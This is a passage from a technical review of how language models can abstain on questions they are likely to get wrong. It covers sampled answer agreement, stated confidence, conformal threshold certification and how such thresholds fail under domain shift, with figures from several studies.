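Agreement was lower on rare subjects for all three models, as it should be, but a system using this cut-off would still answer two fifths to a half of the rare questions. Some of those answers are right, though Chauhan doesn't give accuracy by popularity. If GPT-4o were right on 30% of the rare questions, and agreement were high whenever it was right, more than a quarter of the system's answers to these questions would still be wrong. Chauhan explains the repeated answers as default guesses, such as "politician".

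### Which wrong answers models give

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, examined the wrong answers six models gave when asked for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured the popularity of a subject or answer by counting the Wikipedia language editions with a page on it, and the link between a subject and an answer by counting the Wikipedia documents that mention both.

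For songs, the link between the subject and the right answer was the best predictor of accuracy in all six models, with the other two measures held constant. For films, the link and the popularity of the subject mattered about equally. For basketball players, the best predictor for two of the three models tested was the popularity of the player's birthplace. Default guessing would produce this result, because a model that names a big city when it hasn't learned the answer will be right more often about players born in big cities. Ni and colleagues suggest that players and their birthplaces appear together too rarely for weaker models to learn the link, which could also be true.

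The paper concludes that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones or more closely linked to the subject. The evidence on popularity is strong for basketball, where 69% to 79% of the five open models' wrong cities were better known than the right city. ChatGPT's wrong cities had pages in a median of 186 languages, compared with 75 for the right ones. For films and songs, the share was only 44% to 64%, and about half would be expected if wrong and right answers were equally well known. ChatGPT's wrong directors were more obscure than the right ones, with pages in a median of 5 languages compared with 21.

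Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong cities were distinct, compared with about 80% of its wrong directors and performers. This also suggests default answers, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because repeats become more likely as the number of answers grows. There were 8,667 wrong cities and only 828 wrong directors.

Popularity was also related to confidence in wrong answers. ChatGPT was more confident in a wrong director or performer when documents often mentioned that person together with the film or song, with correlations of 0.50 for directors and 0.66 for performers. For example, it could confidently name a film's producer as its director. The pattern was weaker in the open models. For basketball players, confidence in a wrong city was not related to how often documents mentioned the player and that city together, but all three models were somewhat more confident in wrong cities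 when the player was better known.

These results use average token probability as the confidence measure, so they are only indirect evidence about black-box signals. An answer whose tokens are all very likely will usually repeat when a user samples at temperature 1. But the average can be high even when one token is unlikely. If the three tokens of a name have probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.4, the average is 0.8, yet the name will appear in only 40% of samples.

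### Answer frequency on SimpleQA

The largest direct test of agreement on hard factual questions is in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues asked OpenAI's models each question 100 times at temperature 1, then compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right.

Accuracy rose with answer frequency in every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answer frequency roughly equaled accuracy, so frequency was well calibrated. Stated confidence also rose with accuracy but was consistently too high.

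However, SimpleQA doesn't test only rare facts. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This removes questions that GPT-4 reliably gets right but keeps those it reliably gets wrong, which probably makes agreement look worse for GPT-4 and similar models. Many of the facts also aren't very obscure, since about four fifths of the questions have Wikipedia as a source.

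Later results on SimpleQA vary widely. Agreement ranked GPT-4.1's answers fairly well in tests by Wang and Stengel-Eskin, but ranked GPT-4o's much less well in tests by Hamidieh and colleagues. The two studies used different models and different ways of comparing answers, so it is unclear how well agreement ranks answers to questions of this kind.

### Stated confidence on unpopular items

Stated confidence may not fall when a subject is obscure, because models tend to accept unfamiliar claims. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested this with product recommendations. It grouped users by the popularity of the item they were looking for and checked whether the models' suggestions existed in the catalogue. On Amazon data, the share that existed fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for a Mistral model and from 50.0% to 40.0% for Claude when users were looking for less popular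 items, while average stated confidence hardly changed. Withholding low-confidence suggestions reduced the rate of invented items by at most 1.65 percentage points in 48 tests and increased it in 18 of them.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least famous choices to 0.03 for the most famous, while confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59. These figures don't carry over to ordinary questions, because the size of the drop depends on how often the famous option is correct in the test. When "none of the above" was correct, models chose it only 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time.

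Confidence can be poorly calibrated on obscure facts and still rank the answers about them well. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), models proposed diagnoses from patients' symptoms and gave a confidence for each. All the small models were badly overconfident on ultra-rare diseases, but the AUROC of their confidence ranged from near chance to 0.90 across models.

### Lower accuracy or a weaker signal

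The model with the AUROC of 0.90, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, was right on only 4.3% of the ultra-rare cases. Abstaining can't add right answers, so if a model is right on a share *p* of the questions and the system answers a share *c*, accuracy among the answers can't exceed *p*/*c*. At 10% coverage, even a perfect signal would give this model an accuracy of 43%. When the system used the model's own confidence and answered 16% of the cases, accuracy rose from 4.3% to 16%, so most of its answers were still wrong.

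The signal was good in this case, so the problem was low accuracy. However, the diseases were rare among patients and may not have been rare in text. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap in accuracy between rare and common diseases that appeared equally often in text, but they had too few matched diseases to rule out an effect of text frequency.

Ni and colleagues found the opposite problem. They also tested agreement among ten answers, as well as a reflection prompt that asked the model whether it could answer the question correctly. They chose each threshold on half of the questions and measured abstain accuracy on the other half. For three Qwen2.5 models, they balanced the songs and basketball questions so that half of each model's answers were right in both sets. The table gives the average abstain accuracy for those models, where chance is 50%.

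| Signal | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 85% | 65% |
| Model's verdict on whether it can answer | 68% | 59% |
| Average token probability | 84% | 67% |
| Documents linking subject and answer | 92% | 60% |

The balancing removed differences in accuracy, so they can't explain the 20-point fall for agreement. The subjects were also about equally obscure, with pages in a median of 7 to 10 languages in both sets. But the sets differed in how many documents linked the subject to the right answer. In ChatGPT's results, the median for songs and their performers was 17 documents when the model was correct and 7 when it was wrong, compared with 3 and 1 for players and their birthplaces. Birthplaces also have more obvious default guesses than performers do. The comparison can't separate these two causes, but it suggests that a subject's page views are not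 enough to predict how well agreement will work.

The verdict figures are less reliable. The published abstain accuracy for the smallest Qwen2.5 model is 65.5% for each of films, songs and basketball, which may be a copying error.

Sampled agreement can have a good overall AUROC even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones among equally well-known subjects. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous subjects and gets 80 right, with an agreement of 0.9 on every question. It also answers 100 about obscure subjects and gets 20 right, with an agreement of 0.3 on every question. The AUROC is 0.5 within each group but 0.80 over all 200 questions, because agreement is higher on famous subjects, which the model gets right more often.

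Chauhan's results may partly reflect this. The best measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.774 on PopQA and 0.653 on TriviaQA for GPT-4o, and 0.787 and 0.655 for Gemini. PopQA deliberately includes subjects that vary widely in popularity, which makes such a difference between groups easier to exploit. Someone whose users ask only about obscure subjects should therefore not rely on the overall figure. Chauhan doesn't report AUROC by popularity.

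*SpanUQ* (2026) finds an AUROC of 0.937 for biographies of the least popular people, less than two points below the others. But the method uses the model's hidden states, so this result suggests that signs of doubt about obscure people exist inside the model without showing that they appear in its text.

### A second model trained on the same sources

Facts that are rare in one training collection are mostly rare in others too. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections, including Wikipedia and several large sets of web pages, and counted the documents relevant to each TriviaQA question. The rank correlations between collections were 0.87 to 0.97. A second model from another developer will therefore often lack the same facts as the first.

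When a model lacks a fact, consulting a second model helps most if the second model has learned the fact or defaults to a different answer. If both models are guessing at random, their answers may differ, but repeated samples from the first model would already have disagreed with each other. If both models call every obscure person a politician, they will agree even when that answer is wrong.

Chauhan tested other models as judges of an answer, but not as sources of independent answers. With Llama-3-8B on PopQA, GPT-4o's judgements had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.666 for sampled agreement. The published shares imply that for about 21% of Llama's wrong answers, agreement was high but GPT-4o flagged the error. The reverse happened for about 8%. When the two stronger models answered, agreement had a higher AUROC than the best judge (0.774 against 0.744 for GPT-4o's answers, and 0.787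 against 0.728 for Gemini's). These figures are consistent with the idea that a second model helps when it has learned more than the first.

These results cover PopQA as a whole, as do Cohen and colleagues' good results for cross-examination. No published work seems to measure cross-model agreement separately for popular and rare subjects, so its usefulness for rare facts is unknown.

A user could check for default answers by asking the model the same question about people who don't exist. If the model calls most of them politicians, repeated answers of "politician" about an obscure real person are weak evidence that the person is one. None of these studies tried this.

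## Whether a threshold set on one domain holds on another

A threshold set on labelled questions will work as planned only if later questions resemble them, and often they don't. For example, the labelled questions may be trivia about famous people, while users ask about obscure ones. Researchers call this domain shift.

Like the rule of answering only when all samples agree, a threshold can fail on harder questions even if the signal still ranks right answers above wrong ones as reliably as before. Suppose that 80% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones pass the threshold. The table shows the results for 100 questions in each of three domains: the one where the user set the threshold and two harder ones.

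| | Original domain | Lower accuracy | Lower accuracy and weaker signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Right answers released | 64 of 80 | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Wrong answers released | 4 of 20 | 12 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Coverage | 68% | 44% | 56% |
| Released answers that are wrong | 5.9% | 27.3% | 42.9% |

In the middle column, only the base rate (the share of questions the model gets right) has changed. The signal separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, so its AUROC is the same, but the model now produces three times as many wrong answers and half as many right ones. In the last column, the signal has changed too, and twice as many of the wrong answers pass the threshold.

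The odds that a released answer is right show the effect of each change:

odds = [accuracy / (1 − accuracy)] × [share of right answers that pass / share of wrong answers that pass].

The odds that a released answer is correct are the odds that any answer is correct, multiplied by how many times more often correct answers pass the threshold than wrong ones. In the original domain both factors are 4, so the odds are 16 to 1 and one released answer in 17 is wrong. In the new domain, an accuracy of 40% reduces the first factor to 2/3, and the weaker signal halves the second to 2. The odds fall to 4 to 3, so three released answers in seven are wrong.

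A signal can also change without ranking answers any worse. If a model states ten points more confidence in every answer about a new subject, the order of the answers stays the same, but more of them pass a fixed threshold, including more of the wrong ones.

A drop in coverage can reveal a shift without any labels, as in the middle column, where coverage falls from 68% to 44%. But the two changes can also offset each other. If accuracy were 40% and 60% of the wrong answers passed, the system would release 32 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Coverage would still be 68%, as in the original domain, but more than half of the released answers would be wrong.

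### Certifying a threshold

The error rate on a held-out set is only an estimate, so a careful user leaves a margin. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure does this, and Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, apply a similar one to language models. The user chooses a maximum error rate, here 10%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, here 5%. The procedure then has three steps:

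1. For a candidate threshold, count the held-out answers that pass, *n*, and the wrong answers among them, *k*.
2. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the true error rate at which a sample of *n* answers would contain *k* or fewer errors only 5% of the time.
3. Repeat this for other thresholds and keep the most lenient one whose bound is no higher than 10%.

If 100 answers pass, a limit of 10% allows four of them to be wrong (a bound of 8.9%) but not five (10.2%). If none of *n* passing answers are wrong, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), so the user needs at least 29 passing answers to certify a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. If the system answers only half of the questions, the user needs about twice as many labelled questions.

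A text-only signal is enough, as in the medical tests of *Unanimously Wrong*, where Wang and colleagues certified a threshold.

The bound requires the new questions to be exchangeable with the held-out ones. Roughly, this means that every ordering of the two sets combined is equally likely, so a new question is no more likely to be hard than a held-out one. A random split of one collection meets this condition, which fails if the held-out questions come from exams and the new ones from customers. The condition also applies to the system, so changing the prompt, temperature or model version can break it.

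Even with exchangeable questions, the guarantee covers only the average over all released answers. Suppose a system releases 900 answers about well-known subjects, 4% of them wrong, and 100 about obscure subjects, half of them wrong. The overall error rate is 8.6%, within the limit, but someone who asks only about obscure subjects gets a wrong answer half the time. Salem and colleagues found this problem when they divided questions into easy, medium and hard. With a single certified threshold, the error rate in the worst-affected group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix of questions.

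Abstention rates can also vary between groups of questions that a user might not think to compare. On Feng and colleagues' questions about elections too recent to be in Mistral-7B's training data, the abstention methods tended to abstain less often for elections in Africa and Asia. The test had only 200 questions in total, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Changing the mix, the difficulty and the prompt

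Salem and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, mainly on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They measured confidence by the token probability of the model's chosen option. If the model answers immediately with a letter, agreement among samples at temperature 1 estimates roughly the same probability. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to sampled agreement on such questions, although the study did not test it directly.

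In each of 500 trials, Salem and colleagues split the questions at random, set the threshold on one half and measured the error rate on the other. The error rate averaged between 5.4% and 7.0%, but it exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the 5% the guarantee allows. They attribute this to the small held-out set, but the way they counted violations may also explain the excess. The guarantee concerns the true error rate, whereas they measured the error rate on a test half, which has its own sampling error. With equal halves, a rough calculation gives violations in about 12% of trials even if the bound works exactly as intended.

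They then set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and tested it on a mix that was 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded 10%.

| Model | No shift | More hard questions | More hard questions, difficulty judged by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

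In the third column, "hard" means that the model gave its chosen option a low probability. This definition is partly circular, because the threshold applies to the same probability. The last column avoids this by using another model's probabilities to define difficulty, and violations remain frequent. Many of the violations were small, however. In the third column, Qwen's average error rate after the shift was 9.9%, just under the limit.

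Thresholds transferred less well when difficulty changed more, allowing more errors on harder questions and withholding answers unnecessarily on easier ones. When another model's probabilities defined difficulty, a threshold set only on easy questions gave Qwen an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones. When the model's own probabilities defined difficulty, a threshold set on hard questions released no answers to easy ones, whereas one set on easy questions would have released them all, with an error rate of 0.8%.

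Moving a threshold from MMLU-Pro to ARC made Llama abstain more than necessary. It answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was set on ARC. Qwen and Gemma answered none. Both got more than 56% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and no useful threshold met the 10% limit even on MMLU-Pro, so they had no working threshold to transfer.

A test of transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA is even harder to interpret. Coverage was zero throughout, and Salem and colleagues conclude that the two sets are too different for a threshold to transfer. However, one of their strategies set the threshold using only labelled TriviaQA questions, and its coverage was also zero, even with 500 labels. At least part of the problem must therefore lie in TriviaQA itself. The models may have been too inaccurate, the signal may have ranked their free-text answers badly, or the grader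 may have rejected too many correct answers.

Changing only the prompt broke the guarantee for one model. Salem and colleagues set a threshold with a standard prompt, then instructed the models to reason before answering. The table compares the old threshold with one set under the new prompt.

| Model | Old threshold: error rate | Old threshold: coverage | New threshold: error rate | New threshold: coverage |
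|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.8% | 35.4% | 7.1% | 46.0% |

The old threshold was too lenient for Qwen and too strict for the other two models, so a user couldn't have predicted from the prompt which way it would fail. Salem and colleagues suggest that reasoning spread Qwen's probability over more options. That alone should have made the system abstain more often, and coverage did fall from 86.9% to 67.4%. But the error rate also rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, so either the model's accuracy or the signal's ability to separate right from wrong answers must have got worse.

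### Tests with text-only signals

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses verbalized confidence as its main signal. The system breaks a long response into single claims, asks the model for its confidence in each one, and replaces a doubtful claim with the most specific version that passes the threshold. A biography of Amelia Earhart might then give her year of birth instead of the exact date. If no version passes, the system drops that claim rather than the whole answer.

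The threshold is chosen using labelled prompts. Each claim is given a value, which is the lowest threshold at which the system would keep a true version of it, or zero if the claim is already true. The chosen threshold is a quantile of these values, so for a target error rate of 10%, it is roughly the value that is high enough for 90% of the claims.

Goren and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on FactScore's 183 requests for biographies and on 76 LongFact questions covering 38 subject areas. The average error rate stayed close to the target when the threshold and the test prompts came from the same set. It was still broadly near the target, though not as close, when they set the threshold on LongFact and used it on FactScore.

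This is encouraging, because FactScore seems to have been the harder set. When the system deleted doubtful claims, the area under the curve of error against coverage was larger on FactScore for four of the five models. But the transfer result is an average over models, so a model that exceeded the target could offset one that stayed well below it. Making a claim vaguer is also easier than answering a question correctly. A system can nearly always say something true, such as the century of a person's birth, but that may be useless to a user who asked for the year.

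The evidence on sampled agreement is less direct, since a study that chooses a new threshold for each set of questions doesn't test transfer. Results for a fixed rule, such as accepting only unanimous answers, give some idea of what would happen. In Wang and colleagues' study, 13.4% of unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA and 79.0% were wrong on MedXpertQA, so the error rate on MedQA would have been a badly misleading guide to MedXpertQA.

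### Whether consultation avoids the problem

Feng and colleagues expect COOPERATE and COMPETE, their methods based on reviews and opposing passages, to avoid this weakness because neither needs a held-out set.

Their evidence for the weakness comes from instruction tuning, a different method. They trained a model to answer the questions it had got right and to say it lacked the knowledge for those it had got wrong. When they trained on one question set or model and tested on another, abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8%. They did not run this test on thresholds for agreement or stated confidence, or on COOPERATE and COMPETE.

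Moving a threshold to another domain need not cause as much loss as moving a trained model, because a threshold is a single number and has much less room to fit the peculiarities of one set of questions. Training adjusts many parameters, so a model can learn whatever was peculiar to its training questions, including how often it was wrong. On Knowledge Crosswords, where most of the answers in the held-out set were wrong, the trained model abstained every time. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with classifiers that read a model's internal states. Their AUROC fell on unfamiliar question sets, especially those with a different answer format, and more flexible classifiers generally transferred worse.

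COOPERATE and COMPETE also have cut-offs, though no one tunes them. The judge's verdict changes when "False" becomes more likely than "True", and COMPETE abstains when more than half of the opposing passages change the model's answer. Using these fixed cut-offs avoids tuning on the wrong domain, but they aren't fitted to the domain where they are used either.

The table, calculated from Feng and colleagues' published scores, shows how these fixed rules worked with ChatGPT on different questions. COOPERATE here uses reviews from other models. The table omits its propaganda scores because they conflict with ChatGPT's other results on that task.

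| Questions | ChatGPT's accuracy | COOPERATE: coverage | COOPERATE: error rate | COMPETE: coverage | COMPETE: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70% | 65% | 22% | 34% | 5% |
| HellaSwag | 67% | 60% | 21% | 20% | 6% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 60% | 34% | 34% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| Propaganda | 37% | – | – | 18% | 39% |

The same COMPETE rule produced an error rate of 5% on MMLU and 39% on the propaganda task. Lower accuracy on the propaganda task explains part of the increase. If right and wrong answers had survived the challenges at the same rates as on MMLU, the odds formula would give an error rate of about 18%. The rest of the increase arose because the challenges separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The system released only about 36 answers on the propaganda task, so the 39% is imprecise, but still far above 5%.

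COOPERATE's judge was stricter on Knowledge Crosswords than on MMLU, but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It withheld 62% of ChatGPT's right answers and 71% of its wrong ones on Knowledge Crosswords, compared with 28% and 52% on MMLU.

Feng and colleagues also report that COMPETE's abstain accuracy with Mistral-7B ranged from 25% to 87.5% across the 57 subjects in MMLU. They suggest this may reflect how much the model knows about each subject. But their test set had 1,000 questions, or about 18 per subject. Even if the true accuracy on every subject equaled the overall average of 64%, we would expect chance alone to spread the results from below 40% to about 90%, and further for subjects with fewer questions. The range is therefore weak evidence that the method works better in some domains than others, much weaker than the differences between whole question sets.

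Setting a threshold on a graded score derived from the verdicts would face the same problem. Feng and colleagues computed such scores from token probabilities. For Mistral-7B, the calibration error of COMPETE's score ranged from 0.19 on the propaganda task to 0.45 on MMLU. For COOPERATE with outside reviews, it ranged from 0.22 on HellaSwag to 0.53 on Knowledge Crosswords. These errors are large, and their variation suggests that a given score means different things on different questions.

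### What a safer threshold costs

The most direct remedy is to label some questions from the new domain. Salem and colleagues moved Llama from MMLU-Pro to ARC and measured how many labeled ARC questions it needed. The table gives Llama's coverage on ARC under the 10% limit.

| Labelled ARC questions | ARC labels only | ARC and MMLU-Pro labels together |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
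| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 25 labels, coverage is zero because the bound requires at least 29 passing answers. With 100, the system reaches about four fifths of its coverage with 500, and labels beyond 250 add little. Combining old and new labels helped only when there were 50 or fewer new ones. It also loses the guarantee, because the combined set isn't exchangeable with the new questions. Here the old questions were harder, so including them made the threshold too strict. Adding easier old questions could make it too lenient.

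The labels also need to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues set Qwen's threshold on ARC after reversing some labels at random, coverage fell from 84.9% to 83.0% with 1% of labels wrong, 56.6% with 5% wrong and 8.5% with 10% wrong. Most answers that pass are right, so random mistakes mainly mark right answers as wrong, which makes the system abstain more often. If a grader instead accepted wrong answers when the model was confident, the threshold would seem to meet the error limit while letting through more errors than the limit allows.

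The user can also set a separate threshold for each group of questions. In the test with more hard questions, this eliminated the violations for Qwen and Llama and reduced them from 15% to 11% for Gemma. If the guarantee must hold for every group at once, the user must also divide the 5% chance of failure among the groups, which requires more labels. With five groups, each needs at least 44 passing answers with no errors instead of 29. With the 57 subjects of MMLU, each needs at least 67, or more than 3,800 in total. The system also has to recognize which group a new question belongs to.

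Salem and colleagues' full method certifies the groups together and uses a broader group's threshold when an answer doesn't pass its own group's. Compared with a single certified threshold, it reduced coverage on ARC from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen, from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama and from 29.4% to 8.4% for Gemma. Average error rates fell to between 1.8% and 2.5%, far below the 10% limit, so a user who only needed the average to stay within that limit would have lost much of that coverage unnecessarily.

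A single, stricter threshold may protect the groups about as well as the full method of Salem and colleagues. They compared the two at the same coverage, for three models with and without a shift. In five of the six cases, the worst group exceeded the limit about equally often under both. The exception was Gemma after the shift, where it exceeded the limit in 8.6% of trials with the single threshold and 5.4% with the full method. Most of the protection therefore came from answering fewer questions. However, they chose the stricter threshold by matching the full method's coverage on the test questions, and a user who sets only one threshold would not have that coverage to match.

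If the main worry is lower accuracy, the user can work out how strict to be from the odds formula. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the held-out questions, the user expects 60% in the new domain, and the limit is a 10% error rate among released answers. The odds of a released answer being right must then be at least 9 to 1. At 60% accuracy, the odds before filtering are 1.5 to 1, so right answers must pass the threshold at six times the rate of wrong ones. On the held-out set, where the odds before filtering are 4 to 1, the same threshold gives odds of 24 to 1, which is an error rate of 4%. The user should therefore aim for 4% on the held-out questions, or lower if the signal is weaker in the new domain.

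A threshold on sampled agreement may not be able to go any higher. Once a system requires all its samples to match, a user who relies on agreement alone has to either accept the remaining errors, where every sample gives the same wrong answer, or have the system abstain on every question.

A system could also adjust its threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests such methods on sequences of 30,000 questions, with a target error rate of 10%. Some sequences switch once between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and others alternate between them. These methods need feedback on whether answers were right, which many users can't supply. If the feedback covers only the answers that the system gives, the system will be slow to loosen a threshold that has become too strict, because it gets no feedback on the right answers it withholds.
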